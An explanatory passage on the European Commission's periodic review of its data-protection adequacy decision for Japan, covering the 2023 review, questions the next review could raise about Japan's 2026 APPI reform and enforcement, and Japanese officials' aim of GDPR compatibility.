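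The European Commission must keep checking that its findings remain correct. In its first review, completed in 2023, the Commission found that the arrangement was working well but noted the low level of enforcement by Japan's regulator, according to Global Data Review's *Japan adequacy agreement review shows greater policy alignment*. The Commission also observed that Japan had significantly amended the APPI twice since the decision, so a major change in the law does not by itself end the arrangement.

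That review came too early to assess the 2026 reform. The GDPR requires a review at least every four years, so the next is due in about 2027, while Japan's commission is finishing its rules. According to the European Commission's *Periodic review of the adequacy finding*, European officials should ask Japan's commission for all information relevant to the adequacy decision and seek explanations of points raised by European regulators, civil society groups and the press. They could therefore ask how the exemption applies to records from Europe, and whether the new surcharge and the lower threshold for orders have changed the pattern of weak enforcement.

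Japanese lawmakers and officials have presented compatibility with European law as a goal. Both Diet committees asked the government to consider consistency with the GDPR when applying the law. In its global strategy of April 2026, the Personal Information Protection Commission (2026) prioritized secure and smooth data transfers between countries. In October 2025, before the reform began its passage, the Commission had published a paper on how to respond to a wider scope for the EU's adequacy decision, listed on the e-Gov Data Portal as *資料1-1 EUの十分性認定の対象範囲の拡大への対応について* (2025).
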